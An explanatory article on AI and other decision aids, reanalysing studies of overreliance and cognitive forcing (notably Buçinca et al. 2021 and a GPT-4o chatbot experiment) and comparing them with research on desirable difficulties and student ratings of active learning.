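# Decision aids that improve accuracy while users rate them worse

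## How decision aids are scored: accuracy, reliance and user ratings

A decision aid is any tool or procedure that gives advice, information or structure to a person who makes the final decision. Examples include surgical checklists and software that marks likely abnormalities on X-rays. Researchers score decision aids mainly by comparing people's decisions with the correct answers and by asking people what they thought of the aid. Some aids improve people's answers but get worse ratings. The best-known case depends on a small design choice, whether the screen shows the advice before or after the user has made a judgment.

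In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) built both versions of such a screen for veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The screen shows an X-ray of a dog on the left, next to a list of 33 possible findings. For each finding, the radiologist enters how likely it is, whether to call it present, and whether a colleague should take a second look. In the AI-first version, the list shows the AI's confidence in each finding from the start, with a red triangle wherever that confidence is at least 60%. In the judge-first version, the list starts without the numbers and triangles. The AI's figures appear after the radiologist fills in her answers and clicks a button, and she can revise her answers before moving on to the next dog.

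Nineteen radiologists each read 40 X-rays. Eleven used the AI-first screen and eight used the judge-first screen. The judge-first group agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rated it less useful. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Those 70 were about 5% of the cases where their first answer had differed from the AI's.

Whether the judge-first screen was the better one depends on which score one reads.

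### Overreliance, underreliance and cognitive forcing

*Overreliance* is accepting the aid's advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. For example, a radiologist overrelies by calling a finding present because of a mistaken red triangle, and underrelies by dismissing a correct one.

Researchers measure reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people deciding with AI. In ten, overreliance meant any final decision that agreed with wrong advice. Another ten used a stricter definition that compares the person's judgments before and after the advice. The remaining two assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the decision. Under the stricter definition, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts, a person overrelies only if they switch from the right answer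 to the AI's wrong one. Cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake independently are excluded, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

The strict definition is more informative, but it requires a recorded first judgment, which an AI-first screen never collects. Any comparison between the two screens therefore has to use the broad definition. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of the 22 studies asked for a first judgment before showing the advice, so much of what researchers know about reliance comes from people using a judge-first design.

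Neither definition considers whether the person had good reason to follow the advice. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu quote Fok and Weld's example of a person who is right 60% of the time working with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI when unsure seems plainly sensible, but a researcher would record it as overreliance whenever the AI was wrong. Someone who always followed this AI would have an overreliance rate of 100% and almost never make a mistake. A high rate alone is therefore not evidence that people should behave differently.

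A judge-first screen is one form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes the user think at the moment of decision. The idea comes from medicine, where it covers checklists, diagnostic time-outs and asking a doctor to explicitly rule out an alternative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment and found less overreliance but lower user ratings. They reasoned that people rarely weigh each recommendation on its merits. Instead, people form a general impression of how good the AI is and follow or ignore its advice out of habit. Requiring some thought first might break that habit.

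### Why less overreliance can mean fewer correct decisions

A design that makes people more skeptical of an AI's bad advice may well make them more skeptical of its good advice too, and a decent AI gives far more good advice than bad.

In an invented example, an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. AI-first users, who see the AI's answer before judging, are right in 95% of the cases where the AI is right and 20% of the cases where it is wrong. They make 76 plus 4, or 80, correct decisions, the same as the AI alone. Judge-first users, who judge before seeing the AI's answer, are right in 90% and 50% of those cases, for a total of 72 plus 10, or 82, which is two more than AI-first users. But if judging first made people a little more attached to their own answers, so that they were right in only 85% of the cases where the AI is right, their total would be 68 plus 10, or 78, which is two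 fewer than AI-first users.

| | AI-first | Judge-first | Judge-first, more good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI is right (80 cases) | 76 | 72 | 68 |
| Correct when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Right advice rejected | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total correct | 80 | 82 | 78 |

Overreliance falls from 16 cases to 10 in both judge-first columns, so a researcher who measured only overreliance could not tell which column shows the gain and which shows the loss.

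The general rule follows from splitting the cases in the same way. Let $p$ be the AI's accuracy. Moving from AI-first to judge-first changes total accuracy by

$$(1-p) \times (\text{improvement on AI-wrong cases}) - p \times (\text{decline on AI-right cases})$$

Judge-first raises total accuracy only if the improvement on the AI's mistakes is more than $p/(1-p)$ times the decline on everything else. The improvement must be more than 4 times as large as the decline if the AI is right 80% of the time, and more than 19 times as large if it is right 95% of the time. At $p = 0.95$, a 30-point improvement on the AI's mistakes adds 1.5 points to total accuracy, while a 5-point decline on everything else subtracts 4.75, for a net loss of about 3 points. (These numbers are also illustrative.) The better the AI gets, the harder it is for any design that encourages doubt to raise total accuracy. The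 rule gives only the ratio needed to break even, not the size of the improvement or the decline, both of which may change with the quality of the AI.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) expresses final accuracy as the share of cases in which the person follows right advice plus the share in which the person overrides wrong advice. Knowing only how often people follow an AI is therefore not much use. In the paper's example, the AI is right in 7 cases out of 10 and the person follows it in 7. Every decision is correct if those are the 7 cases the AI got right, but only 4 are correct if they include all 3 of its mistakes. Researchers often publish only part of what a reader needs for this calculation. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance.

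The radiologists' results illustrate the rule. For findings where experts seldom disagree about the right answer, Fogliato and colleagues report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. When it was right, the AI-first group scored 96% and the judge-first group 94%. When it was wrong, they scored 62% and 66%. With a gain of 4 points when the AI is wrong and a loss of 2 when it is right, judging first raises overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, and at that rate judging first would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points. The sample is far too small to establish such a difference (the standard errors run from 1 to 4 points), so the example is more useful for showing the arithmetic than as evidence against judge-first screens.

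Total accuracy can also mislead, as the same experiment shows. Only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present, so someone who answered "no" to everything would have been right 93% of the time, more often than either group of radiologists (91% and 90%), but would have missed every problem. When one kind of error is much worse than another, evaluations need to report the number of each kind as well as the number of correct decisions.

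### How often people accept wrong advice now

Overreliance also occurs with newer software. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants using a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

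In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants had the chatbot and could use it or ignore it. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so they distinguished good advice from bad only slightly.

Participants without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, counting the questions on which they never opened it. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", and the drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a real harm. But the chatbot was right half the time, so participants with access to it averaged about 51% overall, slightly more than those without it, despite very heavy overreliance. If people kept behaving the same way, they would break even with an AI that was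 right only about 36% of the time.

This result does not estimate how often people go wrong with AI in ordinary use, because the researchers planted errors at a rate few people would tolerate in a product and chose puzzles with attractive wrong answers. The follow rates also cover only the questions on which people chose to ask the AI. Still, laziness about an unimportant task does not seem to explain the result. In the third experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% without the payment and feedback, but still accepted it more often than not.

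### Accuracy now, learning and later performance

All of these figures describe decisions that people made with the aid available. They leave open what happens to the person.

*Learning* is a change in what someone knows or can do, and a test can measure it. *Later performance without the aid* is how well that person does the job once the aid is gone, perhaps months afterwards. A trainee could learn a pattern from an AI's marks, pass a test on it the next morning and forget it within months. An experienced specialist may have nothing to learn from the aid and still get worse at working alone because she has stopped practicing. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) as a case in which physicians who repeatedly defer to AI recommendations can become worse at diagnosis without them.

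An aid can raise accuracy now and lower it later, or do the reverse. A screen that asks users for their own judgment before showing the aid's advice might be worth having even if it led to two fewer correct decisions in a hundred, provided it preserved their skills. Another screen might add two correct decisions in a hundred without doing anything for their skills. Accuracy with the aid doesn't show whether users have kept their skills, so they also need to be tested without it after some time has passed.

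### What users report

User ratings cover different things in different studies. After each block of tasks, Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with four statements on a five-point scale. The statements measured preference ("I would like to use this system frequently"), trust in the AI's suggestions, mental demand ("I found this task difficult") and the complexity of the system. Fogliato and colleagues asked their radiologists about frustration and whether the AI had made them faster, better or more confident. Other researchers ask about satisfaction or how well people understood the advice.

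Some of these ratings are poor substitutes for measuring what people do. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that trust is an attitude to a system as a whole, whereas reliance is what a person does in a particular case. Someone short of time may follow an AI she doesn't trust. Confidence can also be a poor guide to accuracy. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot reported average confidence of 77%, against 65% for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not reliably fall when they happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. In the third experiment, however, people were more often right on the questions where they felt surer. A rating may also reflect processing fluency, the felt ease of reading or understanding something, more than the quality of the help.

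Other ratings measure the user's effort or willingness to use the system, rather than her estimate of its accuracy. A user who reports that a task was difficult is describing effort she actually made, and no accuracy figure can show that she is mistaken. If she reports that she would not want to use the system often, she may be correctly predicting what she will do. Low scores for trust and ease therefore indicate different problems for a designer, even if both come from the same questionnaire.

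There are three views on how designers should choose when one version of an aid gives better measured results but users rate it worse. The first is that they should go by the measured results, even when users object. The second is that the ratings count in their own right, because the effort users complain about is real and a gain in accuracy has to justify it. The third is that designers seldom have to choose, because a better design can make an aid both effective and liked.

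## The 2021 experiment that found the trade-off

All three views assume that an aid can improve people's decisions and still get worse ratings. For AI advice, researchers often cite the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which provides good evidence that making people think reduces overreliance. The evidence that people dislike these designs is weaker than later accounts suggest, and total accuracy did not improve.

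### The task and the six screens

Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and tried to cut its carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavor. They chose one of about ten ingredients to remove, then one of about ten substitutes to replace it. Each meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the rest, so the first choice had a clear right answer. Someone guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both choices right about 1% of the time.

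The researchers simulated the AI with a lookup table, which let them control how often it was wrong and in what way. The simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the other 25%, it failed to recognize that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates, which had few. For example, given a plate of rice, chicken and green beans, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the beans. The advice included a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized, so users could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

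One of the six screens had no AI. Two were simple displays that gave the AI's advice immediately. The first showed the four best substitutes, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity of each, and the second added a note about the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. The remaining three were forcing designs, which gave the same advice and explanation as the first simple display but changed how the user got to it:

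- *On demand* hid the advice until the user clicked a button.
- *Update* asked the user to decide without help, then showed the advice and let the user revise. This is the judge-first design.
- *Wait* showed a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the advice appeared.

The researchers recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They excluded 49 who, on more than 55% of the questions, had tried to remove an ingredient that was not on the plate. They also excluded 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper does not cover, which left 199. Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different randomly chosen screen for each block, and rated each screen after using it. The first question in each block was for practice, and three of the other 12 came with wrong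 advice.

### Less overreliance, but the same total accuracy

The table gives the results for the first choice, finding the source of the carbohydrates. The last row is an estimate, explained below.

| | No AI | Simple displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |
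| Gave a different wrong answer | – | 27% | 26% |
| Correct when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people with simple displays did slightly worse than guessing. People without AI got 49% right on the same meals, so the wrong advice lowered accuracy by 41 points. The forcing designs recovered 19 of those points and reduced overreliance, the share of wrong AI answers that people accepted, from 64% to 48%. Both changes were statistically significant, but people using the forcing designs still did worse on these meals than people without AI.

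Accuracy across all questions was 56% with simple displays and 57% with forcing, but the difference was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that forcing would also raise overall accuracy, and they acknowledge that the data did not support this.

If people did much better on the AI's mistakes and no better in total, they probably did worse on the rest. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions that counted, so a reader can estimate accuracy on those questions from the other figures:

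$$\text{simple displays: } \frac{0.56 - 0.25 \times 0.08}{0.75} = 0.72 \qquad \text{forcing: } \frac{0.57 - 0.25 \times 0.27}{0.75} = 0.67$$

Forcing therefore probably lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. This estimate is approximate because the published averages are statistically adjusted for differences between participants, so they may not combine exactly as raw counts would. With rounding alone, the loss could be from about 3 to 7 points, and given the standard errors, it could be zero.

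At face value, the estimate puts the accuracy gain when the AI was wrong at 3.8 times the loss when it was right. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the gain must be 3 times the loss to break even, so by this estimate the forcing designs raised total accuracy very slightly. If the gain and the loss stayed the same size, these designs would lower total accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 79% of the time.

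Forcing looks less useful when both choices are scored. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 3% to 9% with forcing, still below the 18% that people managed without AI. Overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, and total accuracy was 35% with simple displays and 33% with forcing. Neither difference was significant.

All of these figures pool the three forcing designs. The researchers found no significant differences among them, so it remains unclear whether judging first works better than waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. Citing this experiment as evidence for judge-first designs in particular means relying on the pooled average. The three designs may also have worked for different reasons. Someone who never clicked the button on the on-demand screen was working without AI, and would have avoided overreliance without thinking harder about the AI's advice.

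The experiment dates from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and its simulated AI made only one kind of mistake, which a careful user could see. Buçinca and colleagues say a key limitation is that they tested only one low-stakes task. They still expect the results to generalize, because even experts making important decisions rely on mental shortcuts, but the percentages probably depend a lot on the task and the type of error.

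### How participants rated the designs

The table gives the average ratings, out of 5. Higher scores for mental demand and complexity are unfavorable.

| | No AI | Simple displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

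Complexity was the only rating that differed significantly between the simple displays and the forcing designs. Ratings of mental demand were practically equal, which is odd if forcing works by making people think harder. Trust and preference were slightly lower with forcing, but not significantly. If people trusted both kinds of design equally, a gap in trust at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. There may well be a small loss of trust, but the averages aren't enough to establish it.

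On average, participants rated the forcing designs above the midpoint of the preference scale, and they clearly preferred them to having no AI, so "disliked" is too strong a word for these ratings. The wait design's delays added six and a half minutes to a block, in a study that took 15 minutes on average and paid $2.50, but its ratings were not significantly worse than those of the other two forcing designs.

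The complexity ratings are also hard to interpret. On average, participants rated the screen without AI as the most complex, although it had only a photograph and two menus. They may have been rating how much work they had to do themselves.

### What the correlations show

Buçinca and colleagues write in their abstract that people gave "the least favorable subjective ratings to the designs that reduced the overreliance the most." For the sample as a whole, the average ratings of each design clearly support this claim only for complexity. The evidence for a wider trade-off comes mainly from correlations between participants' ratings and their performance. Participants who trusted the system more, or were keener to use it, did worse when the AI was wrong. Those who found the task more difficult were better at finding the carbohydrate source in those cases.

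The researchers had predicted a correlation of this kind and tested that hypothesis. But the correlation doesn't show that a design gets worse ratings because it reduces overreliance.

Even if every participant had used the same design, the more trusting ones would probably have accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions and given it higher trust ratings. Trust would then be negatively correlated with performance when the AI was wrong, without any difference in design.

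The AI's mistakes may also have affected the ratings. Participants rated each screen at the end of a block, after they had seen three wrong suggestions. Anyone who had noticed the mistakes had good reason to trust the AI less, so a low trust rating from that person would be an accurate judgment of the AI but little evidence of whether she minded the forcing.

Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, warn against drawing conclusions about individuals from correlations across people, because the relationship can reverse within a single person. For example, people who respond faster than others are generally more accurate, but a person who speeds up tends to make more mistakes. Similarly, a designer may know that users with low trust catch more of the AI's errors without knowing what would happen if she gave the same users a more demanding screen.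 Comparing randomly assigned screens is a much better way to find out, and in the 2021 experiment that comparison showed small and uncertain differences in trust and preference.

The correlations are a reason not to use trust ratings as a measure of good decisions, since the people who trusted the AI most tended to be the ones it misled. Higher difficulty ratings did not indicate better decisions overall either, because people who found the task difficult were better at finding the carbohydrate source when the AI was wrong but worse when it was right.

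Later writers often describe the result more strongly than the data allow. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a news article for *Communications of the ACM*, Chris Edwards attributes to Buçinca the statement that participants disliked the interventions. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, repeat the abstract's claim that the most effective designs got the lowest ratings. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, write that people often saw the most effective designs as "frustrating, complex, or cumbersome" and that stricter forcing improved the quality of decisions. The questionnaire did not ask about frustration, and decisions improved only where the AI was wrong. (In their own experiment, Ghosh and colleagues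 did find that the most effective design was not the one users considered most helpful.)

### Need for cognition and unequal benefit

The best evidence that forcing itself lowers ratings comes from the half of participants who scored higher on *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The researchers measured it with four questions and split the participants at the median score. In the high-scoring half, forcing lowered trust from 3.89 to 3.56 and preference from 3.75 to 3.44, and raised perceived complexity from 2.64 to 2.95. All three differences were significant. Forcing also reduced this group's overreliance in finding the carbohydrate source from 77% to 57%.

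This result is much closer to the trade-off described in the abstract, because it compares designs that the researchers assigned at random, but it covers only one subgroup and a few ratings. In the low-scoring half, average trust was 3.93 with both kinds of design, preference was slightly higher with forcing (3.86 against 3.73), and no rating differed significantly.

So the people who minded being made to think were those who say they enjoy it. They probably weren't resenting an instruction to do what they already did, because with simple displays they had accepted the AI's wrong answer 77% of the time. The low-scoring group had accepted it only 50% of the time, but was no more accurate (9% correct, against 8% for the high-scoring group) because it gave other wrong answers more than twice as often. A low rate of overreliance can therefore come from mistakes unrelated to the AI.

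Buçinca and colleagues split the participants this way because they were worried about unequal benefit. A design that helps everyone can still widen a gap if it helps the people who are already ahead the most. The high-scoring group got both choices right on 44% of questions, compared with 23% for the low-scoring group. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly benefited the high-scoring group. When the AI was wrong, that group's share of fully correct answers rose significantly, from 2% to 11%, while the other group's rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant.

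However, a significant gain in one group and a nonsignificant gain in another do not show that the two gains differ, and the paper does not test the difference directly. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a difference of 6 points with a standard error of about 4, which is weak evidence. When the AI was wrong, both groups improved significantly at finding the carbohydrate source, and by similar amounts. The high-scoring group rose from 8% to 29% and the low-scoring group from 9% to 26%. Neither group's total accuracy changed significantly. Unequal benefit is a reasonable concern, but this experiment provides little evidence of it.

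The researchers suggest giving stricter forcing designs to people with a low need for cognition, who might benefit more from them and still accept them. The ratings are consistent with the idea that these people would accept stricter designs, although nobody in the experiment used one stricter than the three described here.

### Is it enough to interrupt people?

In a 2022 post on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman said she was disappointed by research on cognitive forcing, including its use with AI advice. Her first reaction was to ask, "all you have to do is interrupt people to improve their decisions?" If a pop-up can fix a problem, the problem seems trivial, and the fix suggests that researchers were wrong to assume people were choosing deliberately. She suspected that the harder cases are those in which people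 reason deliberately from misleading beliefs or intuitions.

Hullman had doubts about her own reaction, because misinformation and misplaced trust in AI are serious problems and a simple remedy may work better than the alternatives. If interrupting people helps, she argued, researchers should admit it and not credit a sophisticated new explanation or chart. In the comments she added that forcing could be a useful baseline. Researchers could measure how much people improve when they merely pay attention, then check whether a more elaborate design does better.

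The 2021 experiment allows part of that comparison, because the forcing designs and the first simple display gave the same explanation. People accepted most of the AI's mistakes when the explanation was simply displayed, so the improvement must have come from changing how and when they saw it.

One commenter told Hullman that interrupting people is harder than it sounds because they seldom interrupt themselves, and recalled driving 45 minutes to work entirely on autopilot. Another thought that stopping to think may be necessary for a better decision but is almost certainly not sufficient.

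The experiment's results fit that second comment. The forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost to the AI's wrong advice and did not raise total accuracy. Either the designs often failed to make people think, or people thought and still followed the wrong advice, and adding a pause does not solve either problem.

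## First view: choose the aid by measured results, even when users object

In the 2021 experiment, ratings of the forcing designs fell only slightly, and mostly in one half of the sample. People who think designers should go by measured results have stronger evidence from research on learning, where students can score much higher on tests after using a method that they say taught them less.

Supporters of this view start from what users can notice. Someone who has to think before seeing advice feels the effort every time, but she doesn't feel the benefit, which may be a mistake she never made or a fact she will still remember next month. Her rating therefore includes the effort and leaves out most of the benefit. In TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, Louis Deslauriers and Logan McCarty, who teach at Harvard, compare the choice to medicine, where a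 patient wants a treatment that cures the disease rather than one that only makes her feel cured.

Users notice the extra step of judging first on their first case, but even an unbiased user would struggle to notice a modest gain in accuracy. Suppose judging first raises correct decisions from 80 in 100 to 82, and a user learns the right answer every time and keeps a perfect tally. Her score over 100 cases would still vary by about 4 points by chance. She would need roughly 3,000 cases with each version of the aid before a two-point difference reached two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

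So ratings probably contain little information about small gains in accuracy. To show that ratings are also misleading, supporters of this view need evidence that people favor the worse method.

### Performance during practice and learning

The psychologist Robert Bjork distinguishes performance, which is what a person can do while practicing, from learning, which is the lasting change. Researchers can see learning only by testing the person later or on something new.

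He and Elizabeth Bjork explained the difference by giving each memory two strengths. *Retrieval strength* is how easily a person can recall the memory now, and *storage strength* is how firmly they have learned it. A hotel room number has high retrieval strength during the stay but little storage strength, so the guest has forgotten it a week after checkout. An old home address may be hard to recall after twenty years, but its storage strength is high, so a person relearns it almost at once.

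In the Bjorks' theory, a learner's performance at a given moment depends only on retrieval strength, so neither she nor her teacher can observe storage strength directly. Retrieval strength fades with disuse, but more slowly when storage strength is high. Recalling something adds more storage strength when it is hard to recall. For example, recalling a new word the next day is harder than repeating it ten seconds after hearing it, but does much more good. Bjork uses the term *desirable difficulty* for a condition that slows or worsens performance during practice but improves later retention or transfer.

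A method that improves performance during practice can lead to worse performance later. In a 1979 motor-skill experiment, Shea and Morgan had people practice three movement sequences 18 times each. During practice, people who worked on one sequence at a time did better than those who mixed the three. On a later test with a new task, the mixed group did better. A coach who compared the groups during practice would have chosen the worse method. In *The Increasing Importance of Learning How to Learn*, Bjork and Yan (2014) conclude from such research that people's intuitions about how to learn are often unreliable.

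### Mixed and blocked study of painters' styles

Spacing out repetitions helps people remember facts, but Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, expected that it would not help them learn a painter's style. Learning a style means noticing what the paintings have in common, which seems easier when they appear one after another. Kornell and Bjork quote E. Z. Rothkopf's remark that spacing is "the friend of recall, but the enemy of induction."

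In one experiment, 120 undergraduates saw 72 landscapes and skyscapes by 12 artists, most of them little known. Each painting appeared for three seconds with the artist's name below it. For six of the artists, all six paintings came in a row (blocked study). The other six artists' paintings alternated with one another (mixed study). After counting backward for 15 seconds, the students saw new paintings by the same artists and picked each artist's name from a list. On the first 12 test paintings, they were right 61% of the time for artists they had studied mixed and 35% for artists they had studied blocked. Another 72 students each studied all the artists in only one of the two ways, and they scored 59% after mixed study and 36% after blocked study.

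The first group then judged 48 test paintings, and the computer gave the right answer after each one. Afterward, the researchers explained the two arrangements and asked the students which had helped them learn more. Although 78% of the students had done better with mixed study, 78% said that blocked study had been at least as good.

These students had seen how they did on each painting, which was evidence against their own verdict, but they may have been unable to use it. When Kornell and Bjork asked 28 of them how each artist's paintings had appeared, they were right for 74% of the mixed artists and only 55% of the blocked ones, which was not reliably better than guessing. A student who can't remember which artists she studied in which way can't compare her scores for the two methods, so she is left to judge by how studying felt. Showing students a separate score for each method might have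 changed some minds, though the experiment did not test this.

The question was also factual. The researchers asked students which arrangement had taught them more, not which they had enjoyed, so the answers aren't a matter of taste.

In a second experiment, 80 students didn't have to remember names, only say whether a new painting was by one of the artists they had studied. They recognized 77% of the new paintings by artists whose work they had studied mixed with that of others, and 67% of those by artists whose work they had studied in a block. Of the 72 students who thought one arrangement had worked better, 64 chose blocked study.

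Both tests began seconds after study ended, so they do not show how long the advantage lasts. Mixing is also not always better. Kornell and Bjork also gave 20 students sets of six clues that shared a missing word, such as "fire" for ___ *cracker*, ___ *wood* and ___ *truck*. Students later remembered 34% of the words when the six clues had come together and 22% when the researchers had mixed them with clues to other words, which made the puzzles nearly impossible to solve. The researchers designed the task to produce this result, but it is still evidence against always choosing the harder method. A designer who distrusts ratings has to measure results and can't treat complaints as a sign of success.

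### Active classes in physics and medicine

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) ran a similar comparison in real classes. In week 12 of two introductory physics courses at Harvard, they randomly split students between two rooms for two consecutive classes, and 149 students completed the study. In the first class, on the forces that keep objects at rest, one room had a lecture and the other had active teaching. The rooms swapped methods for the second class, on fluids. In this *crossover design*, every student experienced both methods and each instructor taught both ways, so a better instructor or a stronger group could not easily explain the result.

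Both versions used the same slides, handouts and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved the sample problems while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor gave the solution. At the end, students rated the class and then took a 12-question test. The test's author had worked from a list of learning objectives and had not seen the teaching materials.

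After active classes, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. But their *feeling of learning* was 0.56 standard deviations lower. This score combined four statements about how much they had enjoyed the class, how much they had learned, how effective the instructor was and whether they wanted all their physics classes taught that way. The statement about learning alone gave practically the same result.

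The researchers interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed, 14 described frustration and confusion, and 16 found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Ten worried that nobody would correct the mistakes they made in class. An instructor could address that last complaint, so students' complaints about a class can be useful even when they misjudge which class taught them more.

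Deslauriers and colleagues recommend keeping active classes and preparing students for the effort. In a later course, an instructor opened the semester with a 20-minute talk on the evidence for active learning and on how a smooth lecture can give a false sense of learning. At the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their feelings about the effectiveness of active learning had improved significantly, and 75% said the talk had made them more favorable to it. This is weak evidence that the talk worked, because the researchers report no comparison group that went without it, and a semester of active classes may have changed students' minds anyway. The survey also relies on students' own accounts of what influenced them, and the main experiment gives reason to be cautious about such accounts.

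Other comparisons have found smaller differences in ratings. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, against 77% in lecture-based courses. The courses may have differed in other ways, so the gap may not be due to the group activity. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups to two versions of a statistics workshop. Students who took part in an experiment and analyzed their own data scored 3.72 out of 5 on a quiz, compared with 3.43 for those who heard a description of the experiment and used ready-made data. The first group rated their satisfaction at 6.68 out of 10 and the second at 7.00, but with only 39 students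 the true difference could have been well over a point in either direction.

The clearest contrary result comes from Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*. They ran a crossover trial much like the Harvard one with 146 second-year students at Baylor College of Medicine, using slightly adapted versions of the same four statements. Students again scored higher on tests after the active session, but this time they also favored it.

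| | Harvard physics | Baylor medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 149 undergraduates | 146 second-year medical students |
| What students did in the active class | Tried to solve physics problems in small groups | Discussed multiple-choice questions about patients in teams, for 1 to 2 minutes each |
| Effect of active class on test score | +0.46 SD | +0.27 SD |
| Effect of active class on feeling of learning | −0.56 SD | +0.56 SD |

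Boedeker and colleagues suggest that the subject matter may explain the difference, or that their students were better judges of their own learning. Those students had all finished at least a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school. The Harvard data somewhat support the second explanation, because ratings and test scores agreed better among students who had started the course knowing more physics.

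The medical students' results fit that explanation less well. In the half with lower grades from the previous year, the active session raised test scores by nearly half a standard deviation. In the half with higher grades, the estimated gain was only 0.05 and could easily have been zero. Yet these students' feeling of learning rose by 0.48. Unless the test was too easy to measure their gains, they overestimated the benefit of the active session. Average ratings were higher for the session that taught more, but that doesn't show that the students could tell how much they had learned.

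A simpler explanation is that the medical students struggled less. Discussing a multiple-choice question for a minute or two is probably more pleasant than trying to solve a physics problem without knowing how, and the instructor explained the answer right afterward. The medical students had also experienced team-based learning in their first year. This is a guess, because neither trial varied the amount of struggle while keeping everything else the same. If it is right, activity alone doesn't lower ratings, and how hard and confusing the activity feels matters more.

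### Decision aids and displays that people overrate

A student rating a class differs somewhat from a planner rating software. The older research on decision aids is more relevant, although some of it concerns the opposite error, where users give good ratings to an aid that doesn't help.

*What-if analysis* lets a planner see a computer model's projected results for a decision before committing to it. Kottemann, Davis and Remus (1994), in *Computer-Assisted Decision Making*, studied it in a simulated production-planning task. Decisions made with the tool were not significantly better than those made without it, but participants thought it made them significantly more effective.

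The same three researchers, Davis, Kottemann and Remus, described an even wider gap in an earlier conference paper, *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*. The tool improved performance for about half of the participants and worsened it for the rest, which is roughly what chance would produce if the tool did nothing. All but one believed it had helped. Showing participants that they had done worse with the tool did not correct their mistaken beliefs.

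Trying out several plans before choosing one takes extra work, so these users were not simply giving low ratings to anything that required effort. The researchers attribute the ratings to an illusion of control. Changing a number and watching the forecast respond may give users a sense of mastery, while students struggling with an unfamiliar physics problem feel that they are failing. The planners and the Harvard students both misjudged what had helped them, but if effort always lowered ratings, the planners would have underrated their aid instead of overrating it.

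Research on displays shows that people sometimes prefer the version that measurably works worse. *When Users Want What's Not Best for Them*, a 1995 article by Andre and Wickens, collects several cases. Smallman and St. John later called misplaced faith in realistic displays "naive realism." For example, users identifying ships and aircraft on military screens liked lifelike three-dimensional icons, but were slower and less accurate with them than with plain symbols, since many ships look alike. Hegarty, Smallman and colleagues found a similar pattern when people read and compared values such as pressure on weather maps. Terrain and other details the task did not require slowed people down, yet many still preferred the more detailed maps.

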